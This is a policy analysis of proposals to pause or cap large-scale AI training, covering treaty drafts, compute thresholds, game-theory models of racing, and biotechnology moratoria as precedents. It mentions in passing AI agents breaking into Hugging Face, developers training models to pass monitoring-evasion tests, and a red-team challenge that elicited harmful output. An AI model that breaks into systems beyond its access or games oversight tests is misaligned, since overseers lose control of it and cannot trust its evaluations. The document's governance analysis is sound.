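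Research ideas are the hardest thing to restrict, because a better training method may fit in a few pages. Barnett and colleagues suggest that authorities could ban certain lines of research, monitor researchers' computers and track where important researchers work. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly extend international authority over AI development. Biology offers little precedent for going so far. Even the American request to leave details out of the two bird flu papers lasted only months.

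Chinese developers already benefit a great deal from others' ideas and from copied abilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and from methods that others have proved, and some of what they use may be stolen. A halt to only the largest training runs would still let them catch up with what American companies had already built, although they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

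## Proposals to pause or conditionally prohibit large-scale AI training

In a prominent appeal in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre's campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later proposals called for safety conditions, a slower pace or a binding limit on compute instead of a fixed-length pause.

### The six-month letter of 2023

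The institute published its open letter in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, during which laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

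No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was more specific than the 2023 letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That threshold had no agreed measure, and OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 used. Several of the 1974 signatories were also giving up experiments of their own, whereas few of the 2023 signatories ran the laboratories they were addressing. Some laboratory leaders thought the request was premature. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because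 models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks.

### The 2025 statement and its two conditions

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

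The scientific condition requires researchers to agree on a forecast about a system that does not yet exist. They can test safety methods only on weaker systems and then have to judge whether the results will carry over. Under the statement's wording, the forecast must also cover developers' conduct, since a company can ignore a sound method. Researchers are far from a consensus. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 15%, people would disagree about whether the result was a consensus, and the statement does not specify who would decide.

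Public buy-in is easier to measure in one country, through a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This shows support for the ban but not what would persuade those people to lift it. Many might accept a safety finding, but others might still object because they feared for their jobs, and only the requirement for public buy-in would protect them. The statement does not specify which countries' publics count, and a worldwide majority could favour development while most people in several countries opposed it.

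Like other bans defined by outcome, the statement's ban does not specify which training runs it covers, so a laboratory could endorse it and continue training. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft treaty, under which authorities would presume that any unauthorised training above a compute limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

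By 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories wanted restraint. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and that Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

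On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out his plan:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices and models.
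2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they can, bearing in mind how hard compliance is to verify.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this a new stance of putting safety ahead of growth. But Amodei had also written that pacing "does not mean halting model training" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). He did not specify any prohibited training run, rate of progress or date. The promise to admit evaluators was the only part specific enough for a company to violate.

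The companies also had commercial reasons to speak. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion, and quotes an analyst who said investors were being asked to pay for its reputation for safety. The essay also helped lower expectations of how fast the company would move. The warning may still be true, but these motives are a reason to have someone other than the companies write the limits. Competition law is another obstacle, since The Business Times reports that it was unclear whether regulators would let rivals agree to slow down together.

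Other powerful people refused, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who said that every company had to make its own technology safe, and President Trump, who called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). In China, the *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

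António Guterres took the warnings seriously, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his view that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem. Anthropic had likewise said, in a passage that Downes (2026) reproduces in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

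In November, Guterres and Amodei both asked for more formal arrangements. Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and work towards a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

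### A treaty that caps compute

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written the most detailed draft of a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and each of the two could block its decisions. The coalition would divide training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before starting. It hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
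- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but further training of any one of them could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. The coalition's technical body could order a pause if a permitted run produced worrying behaviour. It could also exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than a cautious one.

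To enforce the caps, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move all sizeable clusters into monitored buildings. No one could keep more computing power elsewhere than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its rated speed, such a cluster would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore hide a run that it should have reported, but would struggle to hide a forbidden one.

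The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They argue that better methods make any fixed cap less effective, so without these restrictions governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

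The treaty would have no end date, but its restrictions might end after researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Ending them would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but few governments would regard this as a real right to leave, because the country would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

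### A treaty that pauses models when they fail

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and finds that their suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above the limit, while others would ban the largest runs entirely.

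Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty, in which crossing the threshold triggers scrutiny rather than a ban. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models and would not exempt a joint laboratory.

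Developers would find a conditional pause easier to accept than a general halt, because a company with a safe model could continue. But a conditional pause depends on reliable tests, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, yet they require a pause only when the institutes find that it is unacceptable. They don't say what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, which may be the usual result. A stricter rule would require a pause in those cases too, but it might stop most large training runs.

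### Which parts could begin as soft law

Scher and colleagues outline steps toward their treaty, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year and notify each other of large training runs. Only later would they negotiate a ban and test ways to verify it. Scholefield and colleagues would also start immediately with security audits, incident reports and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of compute.

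| Subject | What could begin as soft law | What needs binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Advance notice between governments | Power to refuse or stop a run |
| Chips | Voluntary lists of data centres and their capacity | Registration of all large clusters and searches for hidden ones |
| Audits | Common test methods and invited auditors | Access to a model when its owner objects |
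| Research | Shared work on safety | A ban on particular research |
| Countries outside the agreement | Invitations to join | Export controls and sanctions |

Some binding measures do not need a treaty. For example, a country can pass a law requiring its own cloud companies to identify their customers. Chip registration is harder because even honest participants would suspect others of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues therefore reject voluntary registration, though voluntary lists could still give inspectors a starting point.

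Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether countries enforce common standards. Certified countries would refuse to trade AI products with uncertified ones. The standards could begin as soft law, but the trade restrictions would make ignoring them expensive.

### How a restriction should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the conditions for lifting limits separately from the limits themselves. He examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the agreement to end entirely. Most set out only how a dissatisfied country could leave.

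He assumes a cap on training compute that NATO's members and China have signed, and that the signatories raise in steps. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: the condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government can still change course if its own assessment changes.
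3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier agreement.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
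| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, but developers who expect it to lapse can use the time to prepare for a burst of training. An absence of incidents is easy to observe, but it mainly shows that today's models are manageable. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an incident on purpose.

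Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting a cap on large-scale training, if someone can define it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the cap, but governments might reject the estimate because they weighed unemployment or rogue AI differently. The council could instead check whether researchers had solved specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits.

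Practical tests can mislead. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They succeeded in many cases, but no single tester succeeded in all ten cases. When the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. If a treaty had allowed signatories to raise the cap based on the first result, they would have raised it too soon.

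Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing its restrictions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to accept them. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest build of a large AI data centre has taken. Finke would omit the right to leave if no outside country could realistically catch up.

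His five-year term, like the one in Lander's proposal for heritable genome editing, is based on a political judgement rather than a scientific forecast. It has a more definite purpose than Lander's, because an organisation would be working on the conditions throughout. The proposal is weakest at the end of the term, when a government that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. An automatic extension would remove that incentive but make some governments less willing to sign.

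### An illustration: a three-phase declaration

The declaration below and its numbers are invented. Its full halt ends on a set date, and its requirement for permission ends once a finding is made.

| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Act | Any training that takes a model's total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, including post-training and the compute used to generate training data |
| Addressees | Signatory governments, on behalf of every company that has its headquarters or trains models in their territory |
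| Phase 1, months 1 to 6 | Nobody starts or continues such training |
| Phase 2, from month 7 | A developer may train after 90 days' notice, if the reviewer agrees |
| Phase 3 | A developer gives notice but needs no agreement |
| Reviewer | Seven experts from national safety institutes, no more than two from one country; five must agree |
| Lifting condition for phase 3 | The reviewer finds that outside testers could neither steal the weights of models approved in phase 2 nor get those models to evade monitoring |
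| If there is no such finding by month 24 | Phase 2 continues for a year and then lapses unless two-thirds of signatories renew it |

Now imagine a company with 30,000 advanced chips that wants to avoid the limits without openly defying its government.

A company might rush a model past 10²⁵ FLOP before the declaration takes effect. Phase 1 would then stop all further training of that model, including training to correct dangerous behaviour. The signatories would probably add an exception for safety work, but the company could use it for ordinary improvements by describing them as safety work. Scher and colleagues limit this problem by giving older models a separate, small compute allowance, and a declaration could do the same.

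The company could also have an independent firm in a non-signatory country train the model, and then buy a licence to use it. The signatories could agree to discourage such licences, but they would need national laws to prohibit them. If the company instead paid another laboratory for a large set of model outputs to train on, the compute used to produce those outputs would count towards the limit, but only the seller's records would show how much was used.

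Some ways around the declaration are legal. During the six-month halt, the company can run hundreds of small experiments, find a better method and then train a model just under the limit that outperforms older models above it. The reviewer could respond by recommending a lower threshold, as lawmakers must do with any compute rule. The company can also give notice in month 4, prepare everything and start a larger run on the first day of month 7. With 30,000 chips, it would need less than ten days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The reviewer could spread its approvals over several months, but this would draw complaints about favouritism.

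Developers could also exploit Phase 3. A developer that knows how the reviewer tests for evasion can train its model to pass those tests. Secret tests and evaluators who work inside the company for months would help, but not if governments that wanted the restrictions to end put pressure on five of the seven reviewers.

Finally, the company could train in secret. The declaration gives nobody the right to enter a building, so discovery would depend on whistleblowers, electricity records and foreign intelligence. Better drafting can deal with the rush to train before the halt starts and the burst of training after it ends, but inspectors and legislators would have to deal with secret runs and foreign partners.

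### The case against a pause

Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. If Amodei is right, many people would die during a long pause from diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues reply that their treaty leaves today's models in use and exempts specialised systems for medicine. These provisions would prevent some of those deaths, but a general system might find cures that specialised ones would miss. How long a delay is acceptable depends on how much safer it makes AI. Sharma reports that Amodei considers an extra year or two worthwhile if developers spend it on safety, whereas Scher and colleagues are prepared to wait for decades.

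A second objection is that cautious developers would lose ground to less cautious ones. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the ban proposed in 2025 would "hand an enormous advantage to China". His institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced more than $53 billion of investment towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues largely accept this argument against one country pausing alone. They estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps two years. They conclude that an agreement has to include everyone who could build the technology, though a critic could accept the same estimates and conclude that no agreement will work.

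Controls strong enough to stop forbidden training would also give governments a lot of power. Officials would know where the chips were, approve research methods and keep track of scientists. The United States and China could each veto large runs in every other member country. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control. This comparison favours their treaty only if superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive without it. If superintelligence is a long way off, the world would accept the surveillance for little added safety. Their proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control, matter in either case.

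Stockpiled chips are a problem for any halt that ends suddenly. During a pause on training, companies could still earn money from customers and spend it on more chips. When the pause ended, they might make a year's progress in weeks, leaving less time to notice trouble. Finke proposes raising the cap in small steps to avoid this. The research limits in Scher and colleagues' draft would also reduce the jump, because fewer new methods would be waiting to be used. The objection is strong against a six-month halt with no plan for what follows, but much weaker against a gradual release.

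Safety researchers also worry that they may need more capable AI to help solve the remaining safety problems. OpenAI once had a team working on this approach, and Anthropic still pursues it. Scher and colleagues doubt that an AI system would be both capable enough to do the work and safe enough to trust. This unsettled question affects the best length for a pause more than most others do. If AI can do much of the safety research, pausing development before it reaches that level of capability delays the evidence needed to end the pause.

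### Could self-interest favour a moratorium?

Many critics assume that each country does best by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues tested this assumption in May 2026 with a mathematical model of two states, each of which either pauses or races towards superintelligence. Aguirre and another of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, so they have a stake in the answer, but the team published its formulas.

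A state that wins safely receives a payoff of 1. A state that loses safely receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser receives nothing when *W* = 1. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states by *C*. A value of *C* = 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as winning safely is good. Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence will take.

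For two equally capable states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × ½ − 1

The ½ is each state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A second formula, with a higher result, gives the cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. Putting numbers into both gives these thresholds:

| Assumptions for equal rivals | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
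|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they rate the harm from a catastrophe below 1.6, even though both may end up worse off. Above 8.9, each would stop without an agreement. Between those values, a declaration could be useful because each state would rather pause than race if it trusts the other to pause too.

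The result changes if one state is far ahead. The leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. A promise by the leader alone would then not produce a moratorium. With a lead of 0.3 on the model's scale and the assumptions of the first row, the leader would pause at any cost of catastrophe, but the follower would race unless that cost exceeded 3.9.

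The argument refutes the claim that racing is always in a country's interest, but it does not establish which situation the world is in. The 15% risk is a rough figure from surveys. With a 2% risk, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 3.5. The model also allows only two states and one decision, although real governments could pause, watch each other and reconsider. Roussel and colleagues list these simplifications and accept that competition still dominates.

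They are more hopeful about the trend because they think governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. As evidence, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order and the founding of the safety institutes. The order is weak evidence, since Trump revoked it. He also told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", which corresponds to a large winner's advantage in the model.

The model assumes that both states put the same value on catastrophe, and a moratorium becomes harder if they do not. Under the first row's assumptions, a government that set *C* at 0.5 would race. A rival that set it at 5 would prefer a joint pause but would race too once it saw the first government racing.

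## What made these instruments hold or fail

Roussel and colleagues' model assumes how two rival states would choose, whereas the biotechnology cases are evidence of what scientists, companies and governments did when asked to stop. The table compares these cases with the AI companies' Seoul commitments and the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

| Case | Act restricted | Addressed to | What lifts it | Who could notice a breach | Who loses by complying | Outcome |
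|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1976 | Two listed types of experiment, then a graded list | Scientists everywhere, then NIH grantees | A conference, then laboratory evidence for each experiment | Colleagues, then university committees and NIH | Researchers racing to publish or patent | No known breach of the pause, one documented breach of the guidelines; NIH relaxed the rules |
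| Human cloning, 2005 | Cloning "incompatible with human dignity", which states read differently | States | Nothing stated | Nobody appointed | Countries with stem cell research | No confirmed cloned child; research cloning continued |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Any clinical use | Scientists and regulators | Safety and societal consensus, with no judge named | Clinic staff and ethics committees | Some couples and ambitious researchers, later start-ups | One project produced edited children; none known since |
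| Gain-of-function research, 2012 and 2014 | Experiments expected to make certain viruses more dangerous | Flu researchers, then US grantees | The researchers' own judgement, then a new federal policy | Colleagues and funders | Virology laboratories | No known breach; work resumed, then a federal funding ban in 2026 |
| Terminator seeds and gene drives, 2000 and 2018 | Field tests and sale of the seeds; any release of a gene drive | Governments | Adequate data; a risk assessment of each release | National regulators | Seed companies; malaria projects | No seeds sold, no gene-drive mosquitoes released |
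| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Research with the goal of creating them | Researchers and funders | Compelling evidence of safety, with no judge named | Hardly anyone, since permitted work looks similar | A few laboratories | Projects scaled back or abandoned; creation not yet feasible |
| AI company commitments, 2024 | Developing or deploying a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold | 16 companies, later 20 | Safeguards that bring the risk below the threshold | Mainly the company itself | The company, if rivals carry on | 12 published frameworks; no known training halt because of the text |
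| AI pause letter, 2023 | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | AI laboratories | The end of six months | Few people outside the laboratories | Any laboratory that stopped | No leading laboratory paused |

### Testing seven explanations

Eight cases are too few to prove any explanation, but one clear exception can show that an explanation is incomplete.

Precise wording helped in 1974, when biologists could check a planned experiment against a short list. But the 2015 statement on heritable editing was just as clear that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and He Jiankui did it anyway. Precision mainly lets people agree on whether someone has broken a rule, and it can also make the rule go out of date. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compared twelve moratoria, five of them on biological research and technology,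 and found that newer techniques fell outside some narrowly worded cloning laws. Better training methods can similarly let capable AI models stay below a compute threshold.

The mirror bacteria case supports the idea that a small community can restrain itself, since a few dozen people talked one another out of a project. Heritable editing counts against it, since other researchers knew about He's experiment and did not stop it, as Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study. Small communities can also abandon restraint quickly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a taboo on research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

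Control of funding worked in virology, where it kept Kawaoka's studies on hold after the voluntary pause ended. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* calls the 2014 pause only a "kind of" Asilomar because the government imposed it. Control of funding did not prevent human cloning research, and a team in Oregon cloned embryos despite the federal funding ban. Research on embryonic stem cells also continued with state and private money throughout the federal restrictions, although Herzog and Parson think early-stage work suffered because it was too far from any product to attract investors. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so a government would need some other form of control, such as restricting access to chips.

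National law best explains what happened in heritable editing after 2018. Russian authorities withheld approval from Denis Rebrikov, and in China anyone who repeats He Jiankui's experiment now risks prison. Terminator seeds count against this explanation, because Monsanto had already promised not to sell them when India and Brazil passed their laws.

Low commercial demand could explain the restraint on mirror bacteria, which nobody planned to sell, but not the pause on recombinant DNA, during which Stanford applied for a patent. AI Impacts studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The combined value of these technologies runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, yet governments and companies held back from all three or moved slowly. But much of the benefit would have gone to the public,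 so it is unclear how strongly any one company or government was tempted. The temptation is much clearer for an AI developer, which can charge for its model.

Technical difficulty probably explains most of the human cloning record, but it cannot explain the halts in recombinant DNA and bird flu research. Gene splicing was easy, and the flu laboratories already had their viruses.

The last possible explanation is shared belief in the danger, which the mirror bacteria case again supports. The flu researchers of 2012 are the exception, since they stopped without sharing their critics' view of the risk. Belief alone is also not enough, as several heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe while continuing to train larger models. Public support had little effect in 2023, when about 60% of respondents to a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite supported the six-month pause.

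### Stopping to avoid something worse

People stopped work that they wanted to do and could do in only two of the eight cases, recombinant DNA in 1974 and bird flu in 2012. Both groups had reason to expect harsher rules from outsiders if they did nothing. Fouchier acknowledged this motive in 2012. Herzog and Parson find it in the recombinant DNA case too, alongside real caution. They also think most biotechnology firms later followed the NIH guidelines partly to avoid the stricter bills before Congress. American AI companies have had less to fear from Washington, where President Trump has promised to protect their industry.

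The purpose of a halt also affects who will accept it. Herzog and Parson distinguish three types:

- A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a danger and develop safeguards. The halts in recombinant DNA and virus research belong here.
- A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who consider an activity wrong whatever its risks. Human cloning is partly of this type.
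- A bargaining moratorium stops rivals from taking tempting steps that would damage their negotiations. For example, states that claimed parts of Antarctica agreed to make no new claims.

Researchers can support a risk-management moratorium because new evidence may end it, but Herzog and Parson expect them never to support a moratorium based on principle. A pause agreed between AI laboratories would be a risk-management moratorium. One between the United States and China would also be a bargaining moratorium, and the biotechnology cases offer little guidance on that kind.

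A halt can also outlast its purpose if nobody is able to lift it. In 1975 American officials ended a short moratorium on funding research with living embryos and fetuses, but required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so the research money stayed blocked. Opponents of the research may see this as a success, but the halt did not resolve the dispute.

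### The five conditions for the mirror bacteria halt

The Mint column of May 2026 attributes the halt on mirror bacteria to five conditions and argues that frontier AI meets none of them. The column appeared before the Hugging Face incident and the calls for a slower pace that followed, so its conclusion about AI needs updating.

1. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable. Frontier AI does not meet this condition. More company leaders now warn of catastrophe, but others, including Mark Zuckerberg, reject the case for slowing down.
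2. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability. AI clearly fails here.
3. The community was small enough to coordinate. AI meets this in part. Perhaps five to ten companies train the largest models, fewer than the number of scientists who signed the mirror bacteria warning. But thousands of other people have the skills to improve training methods.
4. No state had staked its competitive position on getting there first. AI fails this condition because the United States and China both treat leadership in AI as a national goal.
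5. The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. AI meets this only in part. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, have urged caution, and in September the heads of several leading companies backed a slower pace. None of those companies has offered to give up frontier training.

Frontier AI therefore meets two of the five conditions in part and none in full. This suggests that the mirror bacteria halt would be hard to copy, but the conditions come from that halt alone, and a single success cannot show which were necessary. The column also presents the recombinant DNA pause as a precedent, although scientists disagreed about that hazard and a university was seeking a patent. Even the mirror bacteria case does not fit perfectly, since Ting Zhu and Andrew Ellington dispute the warning.

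Mint also argues, independently of the list, that frontier AI speeds up research in biology and other sciences, so a broad pause would hold back fields unrelated to the danger. The column concedes that a narrower area, such as AI that designs organisms with little human help, might meet the same conditions.

### A list of 160 candidate cases

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case might transfer to highly capable AI.

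In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas concludes that people are too pessimistic about restraint in general. He cites the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Observers at the time had thought many such technologies inevitable.

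The list is good evidence against the claim that nobody ever gives up a powerful technology. It is much weaker evidence that international soft law works, because many of the examples involve a single government cancelling its own project, and others are delays that nobody intended. For example, English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

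Maas calls the list preliminary and his ratings subjective. Some of the causes he gives are disputable. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries could explain much of it. He says treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk drove restraint in only a few cases.

The Verfassungsblog article lists features that helped past efforts at restraint: a long path to an uncertain result with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. It argues that AI lacks these features or has them only weakly, so the record does not suggest that AI will be easy to restrain.

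### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compared AI with four technologies instead of 160. He chose them because influential people were already proposing their rules as models for AI and because they differ in useful ways. He reviewed the history of each technology and graded the technology on characteristics that affect how easily governments can control it.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
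|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

By these criteria, frontier AI in late 2026 resembles nuclear technology more than genetic engineering. It has military uses, is very expensive to develop, and depends on chips that governments can control. Vermeer suggests elements of nuclear governance for such AI, and recommends the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. If training keeps getting cheaper, the biotechnology cases may become more relevant as chip controls become less effective.

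The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but determined users abroad obtained it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the controls collapsed in the late 1990s. Vermeer concludes from this that governments should be wary of any policy that depends on controlling software or model weights.

He expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless people agree on the risks, though he thinks an incident that made the public starkly aware of a catastrophic danger might change this. The Hugging Face incident, a partial test of this view, prompted a short pause at OpenAI and new calls for restraint, but no moratorium. That does not refute him, because the incident was far short of a catastrophe.

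The study's main limitation is that one researcher's yes-or-no grades leave out a lot of detail. The "No" for military uses of genetic engineering describes policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer deliberately excludes biological weapons from the comparison. Including them would make genetic engineering look more like nuclear technology.

### Why causes are hard to establish

People rarely document something they decided not to build. Verfassungsblog argues that historians therefore miss many cases of restraint, and that observers later assume an abandoned technology would never have worked, which would make restraint more common than it looks.

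There is equally good reason to think that compliance records exaggerate how much agreements change what states do, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare this to a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals. Its orchestras may play as few wrong notes at concerts as those in a district without cuts because they have switched to easier music, so the count doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

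Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% can each deter cheating on a 5% cut by threatening to retaliate for two periods. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

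The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to the cases in the table. The cloning declaration required little of doctors who could not have cloned a child anyway. The recombinant DNA pause required more, though only for seven months. Stopping frontier training would require companies to delay their main product, and compliance with easier requests is weak evidence that they would accept that delay.

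Chance also affects the results. At the conservation union's congress in 2025, members rejected a pause on releasing engineered organisms by a single vote, according to Truthdig. The UN also postponed its cloning treaty by one vote in 2003. An analyst who attributes either outcome to broad forces would probably have explained the opposite outcome equally well.

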